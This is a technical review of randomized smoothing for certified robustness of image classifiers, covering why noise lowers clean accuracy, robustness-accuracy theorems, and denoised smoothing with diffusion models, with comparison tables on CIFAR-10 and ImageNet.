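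With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, the vote cannot certify a radius above 0.95. The 36.5% at radius 1.0 must therefore come from the score gap, and the proof for that certificate is flawed. Dhar and colleagues argue that one HyCAS block is 2-Lipschitz, then state that any stack of these blocks is too. But the Lipschitz constants of stacked layers multiply, so the bound for 20 blocks is about a million. In the appendix, they correct for this by scaling down the last layer, which shrinks the score gap by the same factor. With 20 blocks, a radius of 1.0 would then need a gap of about two million before the scaling, and the actual network has many more blocks. The proof also assumes that the random masks do not depend on the picture, but according to the appendix they are computed partly from the picture's features.

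Some of the baselines also look wrong. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the HyCAS paper lists plain smoothing at 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7% for radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Cohen and colleagues measured 46%, 37% and 29% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so the figures appear to be in the wrong columns, at half their true radii. This makes HyCAS's advantage on ImageNet look much larger than it is. The paper also lists SLL's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 81.4%, eight points above Hu and colleagues' figure for the largest version of SLL.

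HyCAS could still be an improvement at small radii. The vote certificate does not depend on the network's Lipschitz constant, so the flaw in the other proof does not affect it. If the vote alone gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 56.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, its clean accuracy would be nearly 10 points higher than that of consistency regularization, at almost the same certified accuracy. But Dhar and colleagues do not report the vote's results separately. Each run of a HyCAS network takes about 15 times as long as a run of the original network, and the vote would still need 100,000 runs.

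## Why noise lowers clean accuracy

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the loss of clean accuracy. Noise may hide the details that distinguish similar classes. The vote may shrink the region of inputs that a class occupies. Training on noisy pictures may rule out classifiers that a network could otherwise learn. All three effects exist, but how much each contributes on CIFAR-10 is unclear.

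### Details hidden by the noise

Suppose two pictures are identical except for a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, perhaps the ear that distinguishes a cat from a dog. If each of the 192 colour values in the patch differs by 0.1, the ℓ2 distance D between the pictures is about 1.39. For someone who knows both pictures and receives a noisy copy of one, the best guess is the nearer picture. This guess is wrong with probability Φ(−D/2σ). On a picture twice as wide and twice as high, the same ear covers four times as many pixels, so D doubles.

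| Chance of a wrong guess | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture, D = 1.39 | 0.3% | 8% | 24% |
| Twice the width and height, D = 2.77 | almost 0 | 0.3% | 8% |

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the effect of image size with a photograph of a hummingbird. At σ = 0.5, the bird is easy to recognise at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56. Their method for converting a classifier for small pictures into one for pictures twice as wide and high, mentioned earlier, quantifies this effect. It doubles the noise, averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels, which halves the noise again, and gives the result to the original network. The network receives the same inputs as it would from the small picture, so the extra noise does not change the votes.

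Averaging an ImageNet picture in blocks of 7 × 7 reduces it to the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and divides the noise by seven. By this measure, σ = 1.0 on ImageNet corresponds to σ = 0.14 on CIFAR-10. Yet Cohen and colleagues' networks lost about 32 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 1.0, and only about 10 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12. A likely reason is that many of ImageNet's thousand classes, such as its dog breeds, differ mainly in fine detail. Averaging keeps outlines but removes fine detail, so high resolution helps most when the features that matter are large.

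Noise can hide detail without making the vote wrong. In the ear example, the best rule for a single noisy copy is a linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the two pictures, and voting never changes a linear classifier's predictions. At σ = 1.0, 24% of the votes on each picture are wrong, but the majority is right for both. The noise therefore lowers p_A but not clean accuracy.

The majority vote is wrong when most noisy copies of a picture look more like another class. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* gives an example on a line, with numbers rounded here. Class A has half of all inputs, all at 0. Class B has the other half, with 45% of all inputs at −1 and 5% at 20. A is therefore slightly more common than B around 0 and −1.

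Without noise, 0 and −1 are trivial to tell apart. With training noise of σ = 3, the two clusters overlap almost completely, and a perfect learner labels −1 as A because A is more common there. It puts the boundary at about −1.45, so 56% of the noisy copies of −1 fall on A's side. The smoothed classifier correctly labels every input in class A but only 10% of those in class B.

### How the vote shrinks a region

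A class can also lose inputs even when the base classifier makes no mistakes on clean pictures. Take the earlier one-dimensional classifier, which returned "inner" between −t and t and "outer" everywhere else. Under noise, the share of "inner" answers is largest at 0, where it is 2Φ(t/σ) − 1. This share falls below one half once σ exceeds about 1.48 times the interval's half-width t, and the class then disappears from the smoothed classifier.

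In high dimensions, a region must be much larger to contain most noisy copies of a point. For CIFAR-10 pictures, the equivalent of the interval is a ball of radius r in 3,072 dimensions. A typical noise vector is about 55σ long, so even at the centre of the ball, most noisy copies land outside unless r exceeds that length. At σ = 0.25, r must be at least about 13.9.

The ball also starts shrinking at a smaller σ. The noise is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre to the picture, so by Pythagoras's theorem, the noisy copies of a picture at distance s from the centre are about √(s² + 3072σ²) from it. The smoothed region is therefore a ball of radius √(r² − 3072σ²). The table gives the remaining half-width or radius as a share of the original.

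| Noise, relative to the level that removes the class | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 100% | 99% | 87% | 62% |
| Ball in 3,072 dimensions | 97% | 87% | 66% | 44% |

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* proves general versions for two kinds of region. A bounded region fits inside a ball of some radius r. With c classes and d dimensions, the smallest ball that contains the region gets smaller if

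σ > r · √(c / (2(d − 1)))

and the region vanishes if

σ > r · √(c/d)

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because they assume that a class keeps every point where it has at least 1/c of the votes, the smallest share that could win. For CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees that a region vanishes at σ = 0.057r, but a ball that needs half of the votes has already vanished at σ = 0.018r.

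A semi-bounded region, such as a cone, extends to infinity but fits inside a half-space. It cannot vanish, but the paper proves that its tip recedes under enough noise if the region fits inside a sufficiently narrow cone. For CIFAR-10, the angle between the cone's axis and its side can be up to 83.2°, close to the 90° of a half-space. With only two classes, any angle below 90° is enough.

If a region is a cone, the theorem implies that its shrinkage is proportional to σ, since a cone looks the same at every scale. In the two-class case, the noise moves a picture sideways by about 55σ, while a cone with angle θ extends only z · tan θ to each side at depth z behind the tip. The tip therefore recedes by about 55σ/tan θ. At σ = 0.25 and θ = 80°, it recedes by about 2.4, several times the radii that smoothing usually certifies on CIFAR-10.

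These results describe how the vote affects a fixed base classifier, but training can change the classifier to compensate. If a class's region covered only valid pictures, with every colour value between 0 and 1, it would fit in a ball of radius ½√d. According to the paper, such a class has no certifiable inputs once σ reaches 0.708. In 3,072 dimensions the true limit is far lower. Even a class whose region contained every valid picture would lose its majority everywhere at σ ≈ 0.14, because the noise would usually push at least one colour value out of range. Yet Cohen and colleagues' network had 47% clean accuracy at σ = 1.0, where most noisy colour values are out of range, so its regions must extend far beyond the valid pictures. Training on noisy copies produces such regions, so the theorem for bounded regions tells us little about networks trained this way. The theorem for cones may be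 more relevant, but the paper includes no measurements of the shapes of real classes' regions.

### Which classes lose most

If some classes occupy more compact or more pointed regions than others, noise should lower their accuracy more. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* therefore measured each CIFAR-10 class separately, using the same noise level in training and in the vote. The last two columns give the average certified radius over all pictures and over the correctly classified ones.

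| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average radius, all | Average radius, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst class doubles from 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.0. Cats are the worst class at both noise levels, so a user who mostly has pictures of cats would get much lower accuracy than the overall figure suggests.

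The average radius over all pictures peaks near σ = 0.5. Beyond that, more noise still increases the average radius of correctly classified pictures, but the classifier gets fewer pictures right. Dividing the first average by the second gives the share of pictures classified correctly, which falls to about 18% at σ = 3.0.

Shrinking regions would widen the accuracy gap between classes, but so would noise that hides detail. Cats resemble dogs more than ships resemble anything else in CIFAR-10, so telling them apart depends more on small features that noise obscures. Some of the gap also exists without noise, since accuracy in an undefended network already ranged from 78% for the worst class to 96% for the best.

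The paper tried to isolate the effect of the vote by smoothing networks trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, one class had 98% accuracy and more than three quarters of the classes had 0%. This is weak evidence for shrinking regions, because a network trained without noise may give nearly all noisy pictures the same label, whatever the shapes of its regions on clean ones.

More noisy copies per training picture helped up to a point:

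| Copies per picture | σ = 0.25, worst and best class | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55%, 90% | 46%, 84% | 22%, 73% |
| 10 | 68%, 92% | 51%, 84% | 28%, 74% |
| 25 | 65%, 93% | 52%, 81% | 27%, 72% |
| 50 | 48%, 84% | 0%, 87% | 3%, 64% |

The paper takes the collapse at 50 copies as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise-augmented training. It could also be an ordinary training failure, since a closer approximation to the same loss shouldn't make a class impossible to learn. The improvement from one copy to ten is more informative, because at σ = 0.25 the worst class gained 13 points with no change to the vote. At least that much of its loss therefore came from training.

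### Labellings that training noise rules out

In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) look for the cause of the accuracy loss in training. They start with a learner that can fit any labeling of the training images, and ask which labelings it can still fit when trained with noise.

In their model, each training picture spreads its label over the surrounding space, with a weight equal to the noise density. The learner gives every point the label with the largest total weight. A training picture keeps its own label for certain only if its own weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others at that point. For Gaussian noise, this condition on a picture x is

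Σ exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)) < 1

where the sum runs over all the other training pictures x′. The critical noise threshold is the level at which the condition first fails for some picture. Below it, the learner can reproduce every possible labelling of the training set. Above it, at least one labelling is out of reach, namely the one that gives this picture one label and all the others another.

In one illustration, nine points lie in a plane, one labelled −1 and eight labelled +1, and noise is spread evenly over a disc around each point. When the discs have a radius of 1/8, no disc reaches another point, and the learner fits all nine labels. At a radius of 2, the discs around three +1 points cover the −1 point, so most noisy samples there are labelled +1 and the learner misclassifies the point.

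Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so two unrelated pictures are typically 16 or more apart. If all 49,999 other training pictures were at a distance of 16, the threshold would be about 3.4. Two near-duplicates at a distance of 1 lower a picture's threshold to 0.85, but only if its label differs from theirs, which is rare with the true labels. An ideal learner could therefore fit the real CIFAR-10 labels at every noise level in common use, so the theorem does not explain a 16-point loss of clean accuracy at σ = 0.25.

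Gao and colleagues tested the idea on real networks, which are not ideal learners. They gave every MNIST digit a random label, trained a small convolutional network for 200 passes, and repeated this 30 times. Without noise, the network always reached 100% training accuracy, so it could memorise an arbitrary labelling. With noise, training accuracy fell steadily as σ rose, and the vote lowered it further. Test accuracy stayed around 10% because the labels were random.

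The experiment confirms that noise makes arbitrary labellings harder to learn, though some of the difficulty could be that training is slower. It does not show whether the true labelling also becomes harder to learn. Random labels often differ between similar digits, which is rare with true labels. In the PixelDP experiments, noise of σ ≈ 0.25 caused almost no loss of clean accuracy on MNIST with its real labels. Ruling out erratic labellings can even be useful, because it prevents a network from memorising noise in the data.

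In their experiments with real labels on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed as the noise increased. Under heavy noise, then, the smoothed classifier does badly even on its training images, so overfitting cannot be the main cause of the accuracy loss.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The loss in clean accuracy might come from the data, from smoothing as a method, or from the networks and training that people currently use. Only a limit in the data would affect every defence.

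Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such limits are possible. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. Suppose the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and there are 3,071 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.05 times the label. The sign of the weak features' sum matches the label 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.1 can reverse their means, which reduces accuracy to 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Robustness to this attack therefore requires giving up nearly five points of clean accuracy, however much data or computation is available.

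This loss differs from the one Gaussian smoothing causes. The classifier that adds up the weak features is linear, so smoothing it would leave its clean accuracy at 99.7%, but the smoothed classifier would fail to certify robustness to an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 for most inputs.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020; a different Yang from the one who compared shapes of noise) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image datasets do not have this kind of limit. They found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes was 0.212 within the training set and 0.220 between test and training pictures. The usual attack may change each colour value by up to 0.031, so two pictures of different classes would stay well apart even if an attacker moved both towards each other.

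Classes are r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues prove that for r-separated classes, there is always a classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness up to a distance of r. It assigns each input it receives to the class containing the nearest input. An input shifted by less than r is still less than r from the original and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every input of another class, so the answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27 brightness steps, while attacks are usually allowed 8.

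In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes are not separated, because Gaussian features are unbounded and the classes overlap. Both theorems are correct, but they concern different data. The measurements support Yang and colleagues for CIFAR-10, with two reservations. First, their classifier requires knowing every input that belongs to each class. With only the training pictures, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which can mislabel a new cat that is far from every training dog but even further from every training cat. Separation means that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but it does not provide a way to learn one.

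Second, the distances are measured in ℓ∞, while Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness in ℓ2. Two photographs at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 can have any ℓ2 distance from 0.212 to 11.7, so the measurement alone does not prove that the classes are far enough apart for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Photographs usually differ in many pixels, though, which makes their ℓ2 distance larger.

Similarly, smoothing with σ = 1.0 does not in itself force a classifier to get half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures wrong. A base classifier could store all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with their labels and return the label of the stored picture nearest to each noisy copy. At this noise level, a noisy copy has about a 3 in 10 million chance of landing nearer to a given picture at distance 10 than to the original. If all 59,999 other pictures are at least that far away, the correct label gets at least 98% of the votes. This classifier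 is useless in practice because it contains the answers to the test.

Smoothing restricts which classifiers are possible. It limits how fast the votes can change as the input changes, and it removes any class whose region is too small and cannot grow because other classes surround it. The CIFAR-10 figures do not measure how many pictures an ideal base classifier would get wrong because of this restriction.

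The remaining possible cause is the networks themselves. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs problems in which a simple classifier is accurate and withstands random noise, but no simple classifier withstands ℓ∞ attacks. A robust classifier exists, though it may have to be exponentially more complex. The most robust simple classifier is very inaccurate, so a search limited to simple classifiers would show a trade-off that does not come from the data.

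Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when the network is large enough to represent one. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes learning problems in which enough data would identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm from the broad class that only estimates averages over the data can find it. Zhao also discusses proofs that, for any imperfect classifier on a high-dimensional sphere, most points are close to one it misclassifies. Zhao treats these proofs as a warning rather than an impossibility result, because photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere.

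Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy because of how they are trained. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 100% accuracy on the training set and 93.8% on the test set. An adversarially trained one had 99.8% and 83.5%, so nearly all of its lost accuracy came from poor generalisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised its test accuracy to 85.2%. On pictures of house numbers, dropout brought one robust method to 95.2%, within 1.5 points of the best ordinary network.

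Their diagnosis does not apply to heavy smoothing, where training accuracy falls too. But better training does help with random noise. Earlier work cited in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness when training on randomly corrupted images, and recovered part of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with specialised methods.

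Much of the accuracy that smoothed classifiers lose at low noise seems to be due to current networks and training. Training on four noisy copies of each picture, as Sun and colleagues did, recovers about a quarter of the loss that Cohen and colleagues measured at σ = 0.25 and a tenth of the loss at σ = 1.0. PixelDP's wider network recovered well over half at σ ≈ 0.25, though part of that gain came from its more lenient counting. At σ = 1.0, more than 40 points of the loss remain. How many of them a better network could recover depends on how much information about the class is left in a single noisy copy of a 32 × 32 picture, which is unknown.

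## Removing the noise before classifying

The most accurate image classifiers are trained on large collections of clean photographs, and retraining one on noisy copies takes a lot of computation. Denoised smoothing avoids this retraining by using a second network, the denoiser, to remove the noise from each copy before the classifier labels it. With a diffusion model as the denoiser, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86.6% at σ = 0.25, about ten points higher than with Cohen and colleagues' network. At σ = 1.0 it is 48.0%, one point higher than with their network.

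### A denoiser counts as part of f

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser D in front of an ordinary classifier h and smooth the combination:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(h(D(x + noise)) = c)

The Gaussian theorem holds for any base classifier, so "denoise, then apply h" can serve as f, and CERTIFY works as before. The certificate covers only the smoothed combination, and h can still be attacked when it is used on its own.

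Several earlier defences used a denoiser to remove the adversarial perturbation itself, and stronger attacks broke them. Here the denoiser D only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. If D does this badly, the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

Salman and colleagues tried two losses for training the denoiser D. One is the mean squared difference between D(x + z) and the clean image x. The other, the stability loss, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on D(x + z) and its label for x. The stability loss left artefacts in the images but gave higher certified accuracy. It needs the classifier's gradients, which a customer of a commercial image service doesn't have, so for that case they trained D with stand-in classifiers.

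The table gives their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, using the best noise level for each radius.

| | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Denoiser trained with stand-ins | 45% | 20% | 13% |
| Denoiser trained with the classifier itself | 56% | 41% | 19% |
| Classifier trained on noise | 59% | 45% | 21% |

Salman and colleagues treated noise-augmented training as an upper limit for their method. In principle it is one, because a large enough network trained on noisy pictures could learn to compute the same function as D followed by h. Denoising adds no information about the picture, so if it helps, the reason must be that current networks learn the task better in two parts, or that one of the parts has had more training.

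### Matching σ to a diffusion timestep

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a denoiser that already existed. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise of many different strengths. Its training pictures have the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as the timestep t increases. Smoothing produces x + σε instead. Multiplying that by √α_t gives the right amount of picture, and the amount of noise is also right if α_t · σ² = 1 − α_t. The matching timestep is therefore the one where

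σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

These models use colour values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles the noise. A σ of 0.25 on the usual scale enters the formula as 0.5 and gives α_t = 0.8. For σ = 0.5 and 1.0, α_t is 0.5 and 0.2.

Each vote then takes four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture.
2. Convert the result to the diffusion model's scale and multiply it by √α_t.
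3. Run the diffusion model once, at timestep t, to get an estimate ε̂ of the noise, and compute the denoised picture x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t.
4. Classify x̂.

Carlini and colleagues didn't have to train the denoiser or the classifier. Their denoiser is a single diffusion model that works for every noise level σ, whereas Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each level.

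Training a diffusion model on many noise levels also makes it a better denoiser. Carlini and colleagues trained several models on restricted ranges of noise and measured how often an ordinary classifier recognised the denoised pictures. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% when the model trained only on that level, 68.1% when it trained on three levels, and 72.3% when it trained on the full range. Training on the full range also raised accuracy by more than six points at σ = 0.25 and nine at σ = 1.0.

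### Why one step beats many

A diffusion model normally generates a picture in hundreds of small steps. Each step estimates the clean picture, mixes the estimate with the current noisy version, and adds a little fresh noise. When the model is used to denoise an existing picture, the fresh noise erases some of the remaining original detail, and later steps replace it with plausible detail. The resulting picture is sharp but may show a different animal from the one in the original.

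A single denoising step instead approximates the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy copy, because the model is trained to minimise squared error. This average is blurry where the noise has hidden detail, but mostly faithful. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognise these blurry pictures more often than pictures denoised in many steps. Using one step also avoids hundreds of model runs per vote, and a certificate needs up to 100,000 votes.

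However, the damage comes from the fresh noise, not the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler, which takes 18 steps without adding noise. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers on the denoised pictures.

| Classifier and denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, one step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide residual network, 18 steps | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
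| Vision transformer, one step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| Vision transformer, 18 steps | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The deterministic sampler is better in every case, but it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per vote.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The figures at the start of this section come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, in which Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reran the one-step method with 10,000 votes per picture. Carlini and colleagues had used 100,000 votes and reported somewhat higher accuracies.

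| | Clean, σ = 0.25 | Clean, σ = 0.5 | Clean, σ = 1.0 | Radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-augmented training (Cohen) | 77% | 66% | 47% | 42% |
| Diffusion denoiser, original | 88.1% | 77.0% | 49.5% | 63.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, rerun | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% | 57.0% |

The difference in the number of votes explains little of the six-point gap at radius 0.5. To reach that radius, a picture needs about 97.9% of the votes when there are 100,000 and about 98.2% when there are 10,000, and few pictures are likely to fall between those thresholds. The rest of the gap is unexplained, but even the lower of the two results is 15 points above the result for plain noise training.

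Smoothing still lowers the classifier's accuracy. Without smoothing, it gets 97.9% of ordinary test pictures right. In the rerun, accuracy drops by 11, 24 and 50 percentage points at the three noise levels, compared with 16, 27 and 46 for Cohen and colleagues' much weaker network.

### Larger models and extra data

Comparing the denoising system with Cohen and colleagues' network doesn't isolate the effect of denoising, because the two also differ in size and training data. Their network has about 1.7 million parameters and was trained only on CIFAR-10. The denoising system combines a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a vision transformer classifier with 87 million. The transformer was trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, before CIFAR-10.

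Jeong and Shin (2023) provide a better comparison in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. They took a transformer of the same kind, pretrained on pictures and captions from the web, and trained two versions of it. They trained one on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures and used it without a denoiser. They trained the other on clean pictures and put the diffusion model in front of it.

| Clean accuracy | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
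|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained on noise (Cohen) | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| Pretrained transformer, trained on noise | 87.0% | 69.9% | 42.2% |
| Pretrained transformer with denoiser | 89.5% | 75.3% | 48.6% |

At σ = 0.25, the larger, pretrained classifier contributes 10 of the 12.5 points gained, and the denoiser adds only 2.5. At σ = 0.5, the denoiser accounts for more than half of the gain. At σ = 1.0, it adds 6.4 points, but most of that only makes up for the transformer's poor result when trained with noise.

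The denoiser's effect on certified accuracy is also modest, an increase from 55.3% to 59.8% at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25. Training the same transformer with consistency regularization and no denoiser gives 60.7%, though clean accuracy is then 84.9%.

Extra data helps but is not essential. Carlini and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 36-million-parameter wide residual network trained, like the diffusion model, only on CIFAR-10. Without fine-tuning, its clean accuracy was 83.8%, 65.8% and 33.2% at the three noise levels. They then fine-tuned it on denoised training images so that it could adapt to their blur and errors.

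| | Clean, σ = 0.25 | Clean, σ = 0.5 | Radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 83.8% | 65.8% | 55.7% |
| Same, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| Pretrained transformer | 88.1% | 77.0% | 63.0% |
| Same, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 81.5% | 65.5% |

After fine-tuning, the transformer's pretraining and different design are together worth five to seven points of clean accuracy, but less than two points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5. (PixelDP's 87.0% at almost the same noise level came from a wide residual network of the same shape, with no denoiser and no extra data. Even allowing for its more lenient counting, this suggests that network size matters more than denoising when the noise is light.)

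The choice of classifier can matter far more on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues and Jeong and Shin used the same 552-million-parameter diffusion model with different pretrained classifiers. Carlini and colleagues' classifier gets 88.6% of clean pictures right, and Jeong and Shin's gets 85.2%. At σ = 1.0, the smoothed versions had clean accuracies of 60.0% and 30.6%. A classifier's accuracy on clean pictures is evidently a poor predictor of its accuracy on badly denoised ones.

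### Why little is gained at σ = 1.0

Carlini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models "hallucinate" when the noise is heavy, so that the denoised picture contains features of the wrong class. Jeong and Shin's results show what this does to the vote. At σ = 1.0, their smoothed classifier failed on 51.4% of the test pictures. On 7.6%, a wrong class had a clear majority. On the other 43.8%, no class did. The denoiser mostly doesn't turn a given cat into a dog every time. It turns different noisy copies of the cat into different things, which is what one would expect if the copies no longer contain enough information to settle the class. (The correct class may still lead in some of these split votes, but certified accuracy counts them as failures.)

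With one-step denoising at σ = 1.0, the transformer was 15 points more accurate than the wide residual network. With 18 steps of the deterministic sampler, both classified about 54% of the denoised pictures correctly. The residual network's deficit was apparently due to blur, which the extra steps removed. Since the better classifier then made no difference, the remaining limit on accuracy must come from the noise or the denoiser.

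At least a small part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the denoiser. Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the diffusion model with two extra training losses. One rewards denoised pictures that the classifier labels correctly. The other pushes the labels of two noisy copies of a picture apart when both get the same wrong label, so that the vote splits instead of giving a confident wrong answer. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.6%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 32.5% to 36.7%. At σ = 0.25, where the denoiser makes fewer mistakes, clean accuracy rose by less than a point.

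ImageNet's larger images tolerate more noise. At σ = 1.0, Carlini and colleagues reach 60.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 16 points more than Cohen and colleagues, but the higher figure also depends on a much better classifier.

### More computation per vote

Two successors use more computation on each noisy copy. In *DensePure* (2022), Xiao, Chen and colleagues again denoise in several random steps, but they repeat the process K times for each noisy copy, classify every result and take the majority vote. This inner vote counts as part of f, since the theorem allows f to be random. In *DiffSmooth* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues denoise each copy once, make several versions of the denoised picture by adding a little new noise, and take a majority vote over those versions. They report that removing either the diffusion model or the added noise significantly lowers certified accuracy, and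 that the method beats one-step denoising at every radius, even with similar computation.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) tested both on ImageNet with classifiers of the same size. They also developed a network, rRCM, that needs no separate denoiser. The table gives the time to certify one picture with 10,000 votes on a data-centre graphics card.

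| Method | Time | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 3 min 52 s | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| DensePure, K = 1 | 17 min 8 s | 76.6% | 57.0% | 38.0% | 17.0% |
| DensePure, K = 5 | 52 min 20 s | 77.8% | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% |
| DiffSmooth, 15 inner votes | 5 min 35 s | 69.8% | 62.2% | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| rRCM | 6 s | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% |

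DensePure with five inner votes gains 3.6 points at radius 0.5 but loses three at radius 1.0, and it takes more than 13 times the computation. At that speed, the usual 500 test images would take 18 days on one graphics card. DiffSmooth's reported advantage is not confirmed here either. On CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues found that it beat one-step denoising only at radius 0.5, by 59.2% to 55.0%, and took four times as long.

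### Sharper pictures in one step

The deterministic sampler follows a fixed path from each noisy picture to one sharp picture. A consistency model is a network trained to jump straight to the end of that path. *Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses one as the denoiser, which should give the sampler's sharpness in a single run. On CIFAR-10, with fine-tuning, the method had 90.2% clean accuracy and 62.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

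rRCM uses the same paths but never produces a denoised picture. In pretraining, Lei and colleagues add the same noise vector to a picture at two neighbouring strengths. They train the network to give these two copies similar internal representations, and to give copies of other pictures different ones. For picture i in a batch, the loss is

−log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) )

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the representations of the noisier copy of picture i and the less noisy copy of picture j, and τ is 0.2. A second loss of the same form compares differently cropped and coloured versions of the clean pictures. The network then trains on noisy pictures with labels and consistency regularization.

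A single network run now both denoises and classifies the image. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image with 100,000 votes took 16 seconds, compared with 52 for one-step denoising and 4 for a small network trained on noise. However, pretraining on CIFAR-10 is very long, equivalent to about 12,000 passes through the training set, compared with about 150 for ordinary noise training.

### Training on the worst denoised pictures

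Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, keep the one-step denoiser and work on the classifier. Substituting the formula for x_t into the one for the denoised picture gives

x̂ = x + √((1 − α_t)/α_t) · (ε − ε̂)

so the classifier receives the clean picture plus the denoiser's error, multiplied by the noise level. Fine-tuning on random denoised pictures, as Carlini and colleagues did, mostly covers typical errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues look for bad ones. They draw a noise vector, move it one step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on the result.

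The next table compares these methods on CIFAR-10. Except in the last row, certified accuracies at different radii can come from different noise levels, and clean accuracy is reported at the lowest noise level.

| Method | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, fine-tuned wide residual network (2022) | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| One step, fine-tuned transformer (2022) | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
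| Consistency Purification, fine-tuned (2024) | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| rRCM (2025) | 83.6% | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Training on bad denoiser errors (2025) | 75.2% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

No later method clearly improves on Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier up to radius 0.5. Lei and colleagues report that rRCM beats diffusion-based methods at every radius on CIFAR-10, but in their comparison, one-step denoising has a clean accuracy of only 79.8%. Compared with the fine-tuned residual network, which was also trained only on CIFAR-10, rRCM is ahead only at radius 1.0, and its main advantage is speed.

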